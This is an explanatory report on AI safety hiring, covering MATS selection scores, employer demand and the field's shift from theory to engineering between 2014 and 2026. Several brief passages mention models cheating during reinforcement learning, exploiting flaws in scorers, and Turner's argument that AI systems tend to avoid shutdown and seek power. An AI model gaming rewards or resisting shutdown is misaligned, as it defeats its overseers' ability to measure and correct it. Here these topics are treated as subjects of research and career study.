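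The companies rely heavily on their own engineers for implementation roles, because those engineers already know the systems and standards. Someone who mainly wants to work on production safety might therefore do better to join a company as an ordinary engineer and move across later. Fellows from outside have a better chance at research roles, especially if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluations. Anthropic says over 35 per cent of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. MATS doesn't say how many of its 23 interviews were with frontier companies, so this hiring pattern may not hold at all of them.

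Researchers at these companies still need engineering skills. In Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the interpretability team called research and engineering inseparable, and its members often switched between the two. MATS describes a division between research and products, not between research and engineering.

### Which questions can start small?

Small models are cheap enough for researchers to repeat an experiment many times. If a processor rents for $2.50 an hour and a LoRA run takes an hour, 20 conditions with three runs each cost $150. Small models therefore suit questions about mechanisms, such as why training on one thing changes a model's behaviour on another, because answering them means changing one factor at a time. Researchers can also use a small model to find out cheaply that an idea doesn't work at all.

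A small model is less informative when the behaviour depends on an ability it lacks. If it can't find the flaw in a scorer, researchers can't use it to test whether it would exploit that flaw. Small models are also poorly suited to studying the newest training methods, because companies don't publish all the details and a small-scale imitation of the training may leave out the part that causes the problem.

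Detecting rare behaviours requires many samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in a million responses, researchers need about 3 million responses. At 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 billion tokens. Generating them with a small model would be fairly cheap, but the behaviour might occur at a very different rate in the model people use.

| Question | Reasonable place to start | What a small model could miss |
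|---|---|---|
| Can this kind of training cause this side effect? | A small model, many runs | Whether the effect shrinks or grows with size |
| Can this technique find concepts in activations? | A small model | Whether the technique still works on far more data |
| Do models exploit flaws in long coding tasks? | The strongest open-weight model | Nearly everything, if it can't do the tasks |
| How often does this product fail catastrophically? | The product itself | The actual rate |
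| Is a company's newest training method safe? | Inside the company | The method |

Small models keep getting more capable. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored about 15 per cent in July 2023, and one with 8 billion scored 93 per cent in May 2026, according to RedMonk (2026). The test is old enough that developers may have trained on similar problems, so general ability has probably improved less than the scores have. Even so, many experiments on reasoning that used to need a large model can now be done with a small one.

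### A result that held and one that changed

Sparse autoencoders carried over from a small model to a large one. Anthropic's interpretability team published results on a small transformer in October 2023. The following May, it applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger, and found tens of millions of features, its name for latents that correspond to concepts. The small-model results correctly indicated that the technique would find interpretable features in a large model. They couldn't show how useful those features would be, and Google DeepMind's team later came to doubt their usefulness.

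Confirming the prediction took a lot of engineering, little of it specific to interpretability. The team had to shuffle its training data so that the autoencoders wouldn't learn patterns from the order. This was trivial while the data fitted on one processor, but by the 2023 paper there were 100 TB. At first, each computing job read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled data. If each job held 100 GB, 1,000 jobs would have to read a total of 100,000 TB. The shuffle eventually took days.

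The team adapted a better method from a blog post. Each job reads only a slice of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, though this group still needs to be shuffled. The groups are 1 TB each after one pass and 10 GB after two, which is small enough to fit in memory, so a third pass finishes the shuffle. The three passes read 300 TB in total.

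Beginners use GPT-2 Small to practise finding the texts that most activate a feature. The team also had to spread this task across many machines, as it searched 100 million tokens for examples of millions of features. Each feature's examples were scattered through the dataset, so a job could not easily read only the data it needed. The team added a step that sorted the activations into one file per group of features. It put off work like this until experiments had succeeded at a smaller scale, since many research ideas fail.

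Later projects have worked at a larger scale. Goodfire collected activations from open models with about a trillion parameters. Processing 3 billion tokens at 100 a second would have taken about a year, so its engineers modified an inference server to handle tens of thousands a second. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, over 1,000 times as much as Anthropic had in 2023, to build interpretability tools for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It released the tools openly, so newcomers can use them without repeating the engineering.

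In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made Gemma-3-4B, a judge with about 4 billion parameters, much less accurate, but it helped GPT-5.2. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the models come from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after debate. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare several similarly trained models from one family.

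Such a comparison also gives some indication of what will happen at larger sizes. If an effect is 9 points in a model with 1 billion parameters, 6 points with 8 billion and 3 points with 64 billion, it may vanish in the largest models or level off at 2 points. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists as an open problem which safety trends researchers can extrapolate reliably and where those trends stop holding.

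### What can outsiders do now?

MATS Research gives fellows on its technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing in its winter 2027 cohort, and those on other tracks up to $8,000. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month. At $2.50 per processor-hour, $16,000 is enough to keep almost nine processors running all month. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 processors would use up that budget in 400 hours. The budget doesn't cover pre-training. At the same price, the example run that crossed the EU's threshold, on 10,000 processors for 28 days, would cost about $17 million.

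Hosted services remove much of the engineering. With Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, researchers write the training code while the company schedules the processors and handles faults, according to The Decoder. Thinking Machines opened the service to everyone in December 2025 and added a trillion-parameter model, according to its *Tinker* announcement. Fully fine-tuning that model would take at least 200 processors, but Tinker lets many customers share the hardware and uses LoRA, so its users can't study questions that depend on full fine-tuning. The company has offered safety researchers grants of up to $50,000 in credits.

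Outsiders can study the internals of large models too. Neuronpedia, a public interpretability service, says its new software runs one analysis of DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times faster than a standard library, with the same outputs. According to its PyPI page, *vLLM-lens* automatically splits a model across several machines, but researchers have to edit its source code for unusual interventions. *eDIF* (2025) reports slow downloads of activations and occasional interruptions in a trial of a European service that runs experiments remotely. People who use these tools need less knowledge of distributed computing, but they still have to notice when the software returns the wrong activations.

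The models open to outsiders are also close to the best. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by four months on average since January. It said this gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged two newer open models capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's models commercially successful (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

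A four-month delay is probably a minor handicap for most questions about how models behave or what their activations contain. But company researchers can also study models before release, so their head start is longer than four months. Outsiders who download a model's weights don't get its training data, the earlier versions saved during training or the software that trained it. A researcher who wants to know when in a large reinforcement-learning run a model began to cheat needs those earlier versions, and usually has to work at the company that made them to get access.

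## What do job adverts and selection data say about the differences?

Frontier companies' adverts reflect their need for engineers. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 3,654 posts in AI safety and security, each tagged with its most important skills. Research was the most common tag, on 43 per cent of adverts. Policy was on 24.4 per cent, software engineering on 20.7 per cent and information security on 18.7 per cent. Many adverts had two or three tags.

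### Which employers advertise for what?

| Employer | Adverts | Research | Policy | Both research and software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | 17% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 54% | 39% | 21% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 47% | 30% | 10% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% | 10% |

The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, with Anthropic placing 253 of the adverts. Their most common tag was information security, on 48.7 per cent, followed by software engineering, on 39.2 per cent. Most of the security posts probably involve protecting the companies' systems rather than any of the five agendas, since only 52 of the 314 also had a research tag. Across the whole board, research and security tags also appeared together less often than expected by chance, on 5.3 per cent of adverts rather than about 8 per cent (0.43 × 0.187). Security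 and software engineering appeared together more often than expected, on 6.3 per cent rather than 3.9 per cent.

A third of the AI Security Institute's adverts had a software engineering tag, compared with 11.7 per cent at other public bodies. That makes sense, because the institute builds and runs tests of models, while most public bodies write or apply rules.

The tags don't separate the agendas. People who look for circuits, run debates in front of human judges or prove theorems would probably all be tagged as research. The research need not be technical, as 414 of the 1,571 research adverts also had a policy tag. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, warns that writers often leave "research" undefined. It also found almost no public information about what governance organisations need. Fewer than a quarter of the research adverts had a software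 engineering tag, but the other jobs may still involve coding, because the tags cover only the main skills.

Adverts are also an incomplete record of hiring. Employers fill many posts, probably most often senior ones, privately or advertise them elsewhere. One advert can cover several hires, and an employer can advertise the same post twice. In interviews MATS held in late 2025, the strongest hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. An employer who recruits this way may not need to advertise.

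Of 349 adverts for leaders, such as directors and heads of department, 52 per cent had a management tag and only 8.6 per cent had a research tag. Employers may still expect leaders to understand the research.

### Which people are hard to find?

The most advertised skill isn't necessarily the scarcest. Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI in 2025 for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. None of these is a technical research skill. The difficulty of finding European citizens fits the EU AI Office's rule that applicants must be EU citizens.

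Several leaders thought that a short course or fellowship could give talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI for many jobs outside technical AI research. They also strongly advised applicants to publish their work so that employers can see what they can do. 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many leaders gave each answer or which agendas they worked on, so the survey can't show, for example, whether evaluators are harder to find than interpretability researchers.

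### How did MATS score its applicants?

The most detailed data cover MATS's tenth cohort, which ran in summer 2026, and come from 31 unsigned analyses from May 2026 on a website separate from MATS's own. The analyses use application data that MATS would hold privately, give the same numbers of fellows (120) and mentors (100) as MATS's *Summer 2026*, and recommend changes for the next cohort. Someone working for or with MATS therefore probably produced them, but they aren't an official account. MATS's official account (MATS, 2026) mentions reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, but doesn't say how much each counts. The commentary in the unsigned analyses sometimes contradicts their tables, so the tables are the safer guide.

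According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, mentors ranked 189 of them and 126 received offers. A language model scored the applications for the Empirical track against a rubric, and roughly the top 600 went on to the mentors. The score was

total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

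ML engineering (building and training machine-learning systems) therefore made up 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175 of the total, software engineering 0.105 and mathematics 0.07.

MATS also multiplied the research score by a relevance factor. The factor was 1 for research close to the applicant's chosen projects, 0.85 for "adjacent" research and 0.60 for "distant" research. Because the research score had a weight of 0.50, an excellent researcher from a distant field could lose 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the total, more than the whole ML engineering component.

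For example, suppose two applicants score 4 out of 4 on everything, except that one has done distant research and the other scores 0 on ML engineering. The first gets 0.50 × 0.60 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.2. The second has a technical execution score of 2 and gets 0.50 × 4 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.3. The penalty for distant research rises with the research score. An applicant with a research score of 2 would lose only 0.4 points for distance, less than the 0.7 points they would lose by scoring 0 instead of 4 on ML engineering.

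These weights are consistent with MATS's statement that machine learning experience is helpful but not required. They are less favourable to the mathematicians and physicists MATS also encourages to apply, if the language model classed their research as distant.

The governance tracks, which scored analytical communication instead of technical execution, adjusted research skills for both policy relevance and technical relevance.

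### Does the score predict whom mentors choose?

The analyses measure prediction with the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. For example, if the ranked applicants scored 3.4 and 2.6 and the others scored 3.0, 2.5 and 2.1, the ranked applicant would have the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

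| Predictor | Applicants | Ranked | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical total, all applicants | 1,683 | 147 | 0.823 | 0.789 to 0.855 |
| Empirical total, those who reached mentors | 791 | 147 | 0.678 | 0.631 to 0.724 |
| Policy and Strategy total | 445 | 30 | 0.706 | 0.584 to 0.808 |
| Technical Governance total | 373 | 25 | 0.752 | 0.645 to 0.851 |
| Research skills alone (governance) | 423 | 32 | 0.790 | 0.730 to 0.845 |
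| Analytical communication alone (governance) | 423 | 32 | 0.664 | 0.573 to 0.742 |

The first figure overstates how well the empirical score predicts mentors' rankings. It includes applicants whom mentors couldn't rank because MATS had used the score to screen them out. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* therefore treats 0.678 as the more accurate figure. The governance figures also include applicants who never reached a mentor, so they may be too high as well.

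The table in *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* gives an AUC of 0.664 for analytical communication and 0.790 for research skills, which doesn't support the commentary's claim that the two predict about equally well. The intervals overlap slightly, but that isn't evidence that the two are equal. The commentary also claims that communication captures something research skills miss. Testing that would require a model that used both scores, to see whether communication still helped once research skills were known. Mentors ranked none of the 91 governance applicants with weak research scores, so good communication evidently didn't make up for weak research. A separate writing test, which 82 applicants took, had an AUC of 0.533, barely better than chance.

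MATS chose the empirical weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* instead fitted weights to the mentors' choices among 480 applicants. Research skills got 0.57, mathematics 0.23, software engineering 0.15, soft skills 0.05 and ML engineering 0. The exact weights made little difference, since the fitted weights had an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.674 for MATS's own and 0.675 for five equal weights, and the intervals overlap heavily.

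The zero for ML engineering doesn't show that the skill is useless. These applicants had already passed a stage that rewarded it, and people who are good at it may also score well on software engineering and mathematics, which makes its separate contribution hard to estimate.

### Do mentors in different agendas want different people?

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* is the only part of the data that separates agendas. It groups mentors' research streams into interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations, and control and oversight. Control is the study of how to stop a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. For each group, the analysis estimates how each score affected the odds that a mentor would rank an applicant, holding the other scores fixed. The table converts these estimates into how many times higher or lower the odds are when a score is one standard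 deviation higher, a typical gap between applicants.

| Score | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 2.25 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| ML engineering | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Software engineering | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| Mathematics | 3.19 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| Soft skills | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.58 |

For an interpretability applicant with a 10 per cent chance of being ranked (odds of 1 to 9), a mathematics score one standard deviation higher would multiply the odds by 3.19 and raise the chance to about 26 per cent. Mathematics made little difference in the other two groups. The commentary says control and oversight mentors counted it strongly against applicants, but the estimate behind the 1.16 is slightly positive.

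ML engineering had almost the same effect in all three groups, which fits the idea that they share a core of empirical skills. Software engineering mattered most in control and oversight.

The estimates are rough, since interpretability mentors ranked only 41 people and some of them lacked the complete scores needed for the calculation. The analysis gives no intervals for the individual effects and leaves out Neel Nanda's stream, which selects fellows separately. Nanda discourages most newcomers from studying much mathematics beyond the basics, so including his stream might have lowered the figure of 3.19. Scalable oversight doesn't have its own group, so the last column could mainly reflect control.

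It is hard to believe that the negative figure for soft skills in evaluations means mentors avoid people who communicate well, since evaluators have to explain their results to officials. According to the analysis, negative effects often arise when scores overlap, and "soft skills" may mean different things in different streams.

Mentors also differ within a group. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared 25 streams' rankings of applicants with rankings by the applicants' total scores. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means one reverses the other. But each stream ranked only 5 to 24 people, and with five people, a correlation of −0.60 can easily arise by chance.

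### Do the people mentors choose do better research?

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* counts an applicant as ranked if at least one stream ranked them. Streams rank applicants before they do any research in the programme. The tenth cohort had no ratings of fellows' work when the analyses appeared, so evidence on performance comes from earlier cohorts.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores on the timed coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but their correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

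Using all the application data together helps only somewhat. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. These figures overstate how well the data predict ratings, because with so few people, even useless measures will fit the ratings to some extent by luck. On average, *k* useless measures will explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation among *n* people. The 34 per cent came from about nine measures and 67 fellows, so luck alone would explain around 9/66, or 14 per cent.

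Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants to their joint stream a five-hour engineering task, which 87 completed. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the empirical score and the task result, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. As with the coding test, earlier selection had narrowed the range of scores, which could hide a real relationship. The correlation was 0.15 for software engineering and −0.17 for mathematics, though both intervals include zero.

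Reviewers' scores for publication record were better predictors. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* calls them a consistent signal for both mentors' ratings and publications after the programme. But people who have published before may publish again for many reasons, such as good collaborators, so this doesn't show which ability helped them.

None of these performance results is broken down by agenda, so they don't show whether interpretability mentors favour mathematicians because mathematicians do better interpretability research or because the mentors are mathematicians themselves. But MATS does select empirical applicants differently. For winter 2027, it gives them standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill before they choose streams, while applicants to every other track go straight to choosing streams.

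## How did the skills in demand change between 2014 and 2026?

MATS can test applicants on coding and research taste because most of its fellows will run experiments on models. In 2014 safety researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was looking for mathematicians. Over the next twelve years employers sought programmers, then engineers, then fast experimenters, and most recently people who can supervise others. Advances in AI caused much of this change, but not all of it.

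### Mathematicians and logicians, 2014 to 2016

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) is about systems that would outperform the best human minds at nearly everything. No such system existed, so MIRI's researchers tried to work out on paper what it would mean for one to be safe. In a study guide from the same period, MIRI told prospective researchers that its work was "primarily in mathematics (as opposed to software engineering or machine learning, as many expect)".

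The guide begins with set theory, computability, logic and probability. Researchers needed these subjects to work on logical uncertainty, one of the guide's open problems. Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to anything that follows logically from what a reasoner knows. Whether a particular 200-digit number is prime follows from arithmetic, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't done the calculation might sensibly say 1 in 460, roughly the proportion of numbers that long that are prime. MIRI wanted a theory of how to assign such probabilities. Working on this required knowing what probability theory assumes and what logic can prove, and knowledge of neural networks would have helped little.

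MIRI had dropped machine learning, algorithms and functional programming from an older reading list. MIRI researcher Nate Soares defended the narrower list by comparing safety research to Claude Shannon's work on chess. In 1950 Shannon described a method that would play perfect chess if it had unlimited computing power. Getting from there to a program that could beat the world champion took about half a century and a great deal of practical knowledge. Soares thought safety research was still at Shannon's stage, and that knowledge of real AI systems would become crucial later.

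One reader, who was trying to build a general AI in their spare time, objected that practical programs always simplify the theory, and that a simplification could remove the assumption that made a design safe. They recommended working from theory and practice at once, as some search algorithms work from both ends of a route to reduce the number of possibilities they check. Soares replied that nobody could yet search for safe designs, because nobody had defined "safe" precisely enough to recognise one. He added that MIRI had only three people for this research and couldn't try every approach.

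MIRI's requirements therefore described what a team of three wanted in its colleagues, and are little evidence of what AI researchers in general needed. Progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was already giving those researchers another way to start working on AI safety. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which posed safety questions about machine-learning systems, such as how to stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in its reward. Machine-learning researchers could start on such questions without first studying set theory.

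### Programmers and engineers, 2017 to 2021

By November 2018, three teams outside MIRI were dedicated to technical alignment, according to MIRI's *2018 Update*. They were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI had made a new, engineering-heavy programme its main focus in 2017, and it now wanted "people who natively think in math or code". They had to be as capable as a very good Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience.

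MIRI was still recruiting mathematicians for agent foundations, and directed them to its summer fellowship instead. One attraction of the new work was clear feedback, such as whether code type-checks. A type checker rejects code that combines incompatible kinds of data. It usually finishes within seconds, far sooner than a theorist learns whether a definition is useful.

MIRI, the best-known theory group in the field, was therefore recruiting programmers well before language models could do much. It said that deep learning had made AI research livelier in general, but that its own work was not particularly focused on neural networks. It also decided to keep most of its results private, and expected this to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", and MIRI quoted the passage when it next changed direction.

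In 2019, Irving and Askell called for social scientists to study how people judge debates. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, had a larger effect on hiring. Jones (2021), an engineer at Anthropic, explained why in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. GPT-3 did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks, and it plausibly had some of the same faults that would make later systems dangerous. Researchers who could previously only predict what might go wrong could now run experiments.

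Those experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size. Jones asked potential recruits two things. The first was whether, with a few weeks' work, they could "write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major ML library", which he chose because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. The second was whether they could give a thoughtful answer about AI and the future. Experience with distributed systems and the ability to read machine-learning papers were useful extras, but some of Anthropic's engineers had neither.

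Jones also thought the distinction between engineers and researchers was disappearing. Previously, researchers wrote a rough prototype and engineers tidied it up. By 2021 the prototype itself took serious engineering. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and one of Anthropic's most research-focused staff had spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different machines call one another.

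He was recruiting for his own employer, though he reported that several other safety organisations had the same shortage. A year later, Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the appeal to web developers, designers and product managers. Ought was building an AI research assistant, so it was also hiring for the skills it said the field needed.

### Fast experimenters, 2022 to 2024

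OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly had 100 million users within two months, according to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Outsiders could now test a capable model by typing into a chat window, which is the first step in Ethan Perez's 2024 advice on experiments. Training a large model still took the engineering that Jones described, but researchers could study many questions about behaviour without it. When a first result takes an afternoon, a team can have more ideas than people to test them, which is roughly what MATS found when it interviewed employers in 2024.

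The advice to newcomers had already changed. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) told people from physics and mathematics that they could start deep-learning research with first-year undergraduate mathematics, and that "coding skill is a much more important prerequisite." He said even people who preferred theory should expect to work with models regularly. He warned junior researchers that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and that they would have to produce these themselves. His main exception was threat modelling, though he thought most of that was too vague to be useful.

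Ngo's advice also shows how recent some of the demand is. He listed evaluations among the important but less central areas, and noted that researchers had published little on them. Three years later, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute were advertising for specialists in them. In governance, where there were not yet many posts for people with technical skills, he named about two dozen topics he wished someone were a world expert in, including tamper-evident logs on AI chips and ways to detect hidden data centres. He thought someone with no background could advance one of these within six months.

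In the 2024 interviews, demand varied by employer. Safety teams at the leading companies had a backlog of experiments and questions not yet turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators, who could run a series of experiments without stopping to formalise each result. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also most wanted Iterators, but those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, because at around 20 people the founders could no longer manage everyone themselves. Universities mainly wanted Iterators too, but valued Connectors more than other employers did, since academics care about how today's models relate to older ideas in AI.

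Elsewhere, few employers wanted a Connector, though most would have made an exception for someone with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee complained that plenty of people had ideas but few of the ideas were good. In a later comment, Yams and colleagues wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. On those numbers, Connectors would be 2 or 3 per cent of new staff. However, many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be Connectors.

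The ratio of 50 to 10 also helps explain why some teams said that managers were their most urgent need. In the same discussion, yams and colleagues estimated that one new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A team may need far fewer managers than Iterators but be unable to hire any Iterators until it finds a manager, so a count of vacancies would not show how urgently it needs the manager.

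Funders of independent researchers thought there were enough talented applicants, and they too wanted more proposals on a few established directions rather than many new agendas. This made it harder for a newcomer with an original idea to get a job or a grant.

### Did theory shrink?

MIRI changed direction again in its 2024 strategy update, which put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Its new priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

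This required different staff, and one reader wondered whether people MIRI had recruited for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do policy work. A MIRI researcher dissented in a note to the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that it should turn to technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. MIRI did some of this, and later in 2024 a member of its communications team described a new Technical Governance Team alongside "some alignment research (though much less than before)".

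MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote that MIRI had eliminated it and that he had been out of a job for over a month (Demski (2024), *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*).

The progress of language models only partly explains MIRI's move away from theory. MIRI had already judged its 2017 programme a failure, and it cited the new openness of governments as well as the progress of AI. Its decision also affected few people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts MIRI's staff at 10 full-time equivalents and the technical field at 620 in 2025, compared with about 300 in an estimate from 2022. Even if all ten had stopped doing research, the field would have gained about 30 people for each one it lost.

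The headcount isn't a good measure of theory, though. The analysis lists MIRI as having closed in 2024, but MIRI changed its work and some of its theorists carried on elsewhere. The analysis also gives only one figure for each organisation, so it can't show a team growing and then shrinking. Soares counted three researchers at MIRI around 2014, which suggests that its theory work grew for some years before it ended.

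Theory's share of the field can fall sharply even if no theorist leaves. If a hypothetical field grows from 20 researchers to 600 while its theorists double from 10 to 20, their share drops from 50 per cent to about 3. Growth of this kind probably explains most of the shift towards engineering. The headcounts aren't enough to tell whether the total number of theorists rose or fell, but the people who depended on MIRI's salaries did lose them in 2024.

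The requirements for theorists didn't become easier either. In 2024, while employers were asking MATS for Iterators, Vanessa Kosoy still wanted applicants to her MATS agent foundations stream to have experience of "Proving difficult original theorems". MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists functional analysis and general topology as relevant background, and applicants had to solve mathematical problems. The listing doesn't include machine-learning engineering among the skills sought.

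Governments, especially Britain's, have since begun to fund theory again. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit that supports mathematical AI research, welcomed a new funding stream from ARIA, the UK government's agency for ambitious research. In 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme that covers both experiments and theoretical subjects such as complexity theory.

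Some of the new demand is for theorists with different skills. MIRI's 2014 guide prepared people to study ideal reasoners with logic and set theory. The Alignment Research Center's recent work on estimating a network's average output requires probability and careful error analysis, and its researchers check their algorithms by running them. A logician trained from MIRI's guide would be ready for Demski's stream at MATS in 2026, but would have much to learn before joining the Center's stream.

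### People who can supervise, 2025 to 2026

By late 2025 employers were short of senior people. MATS found in its second set of interviews that many organisations had money and applicants but nobody to supervise new staff. If an organisation has three senior researchers who can each supervise four people, it has room for 12 juniors, and it can't take more, even with twice the budget, unless it finds another supervisor.

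Employers responded by hiring researchers who could set their own agenda and make "good prioritization decisions without constant guidance". Such people are usually senior already, so juniors had trouble getting the experience they needed to be hired. Some employers found a three-month fellowship too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A few large organisations did have people free to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

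The main technical cause of change in this period was the arrival of coding agents. Some teams at the leading companies told MATS that the way they work had completely changed in three years, and teams were starting to use agents that build whole features unaided. Writing a new feature was half of Jones's test in 2021, but an engineer who could do only that would now be competing with these agents.

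According to the interviews, experienced engineers notice when an AI agent's code is poorly designed and tell it what to change, while junior engineers often accept the code as it is and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers therefore expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to place more value on research taste and the ability to direct AI systems. Some job adverts already reflect this, such as those for the AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team.

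The table compares what MATS heard in its two sets of interviews.

| Type | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | What employers expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterators | Wanted most by company teams and small organisations | Still strongly preferred | Less junior execution work within two to five years |
| Connectors | Little interest, except in people with a strong record | MATS thought training them might now be worth more than training Iterators | More valuable within two years, according to most technical organisations |
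| Amplifiers | Wanted most by organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing demand, especially in governance | Continued need as the field expands |

The middle entry for Connectors is MATS's judgement about what would help the field, and employers weren't yet hiring that way. They expected Connectors to become more useful because AI would do more of the routine experiments, and choosing what to investigate would be the scarce skill.

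Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, put more emphasis on Amplifiers. About 18 months after the first study, he told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that they were the field's most overlooked opportunity. He compared them to technical programme managers in software. Relatively few MATS fellows had gone into such roles, and he knew of no clear route for training them. MATS had plenty of applicants for operations jobs and had hired 2 or 3 per cent of them, but Kidd regarded operations as different from Amplifier work. He also still considered mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety.

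### How have the predictions fared?

Yams and colleagues wrote that their 2024 interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently point in the same direction, so there is no firm forecast to check. They also warned readers to treat the rankings as true only for that moment. When a reader asked in a comment on the 2025 study how well the earlier one had held up, MATS gave only an informal impression that the three types were still "pretty solid" and that the emphasis was shifting. Companies still wanted Iterators, but they admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years, and were looking for people who combined the strengths of an Iterator and a Connector.

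The earlier predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change", according to the reply. That assessment is generous, given that the study's interviewees disagreed about the future, and it comes from the organisation that ran both studies. A fairer reading is that the 2024 rankings matched demand over the following 18 months reasonably well, since employers still wanted Iterators and Amplifiers.

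The 2025 expectation about Connectors is more specific and covers the two years to late 2027. It may be right about what employers will value even if they hire few Connectors, because one person's agenda can occupy a whole team, especially if agents run the experiments. Automation aside, employers also had reason to want people with good research taste, because they need less supervision, which these organisations lacked. If more senior researchers become available to mentor, demand for fast but inexperienced Iterators could recover, at least for work that agents still do badly.

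## What happens when theorists move to work on language models?

If employers come to value Connectors more, some of their hires may be former theorists. All four Connectors whom yams and colleagues name have some background in theory. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner each published theoretical work before they worked on language models, and Buck Shlegeris came from MIRI. Their comments on the change give some idea of which abilities they brought and which they lacked.

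### Turner's theorems and the maze

In 2019 Turner, then a doctoral student, thought he could prove that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power. The intuition is that a switched-off system can do little towards almost any goal. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the reward for each of the four outcomes is drawn at random in the same way, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is better under three quarters of the possible rewards.

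Turner's measure of power is roughly the reward an agent could get by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent can still choose among *k* final outcomes, this works out as

power = E[max(*R*₁, …, *R*ₖ)] = *k*/(*k* + 1)

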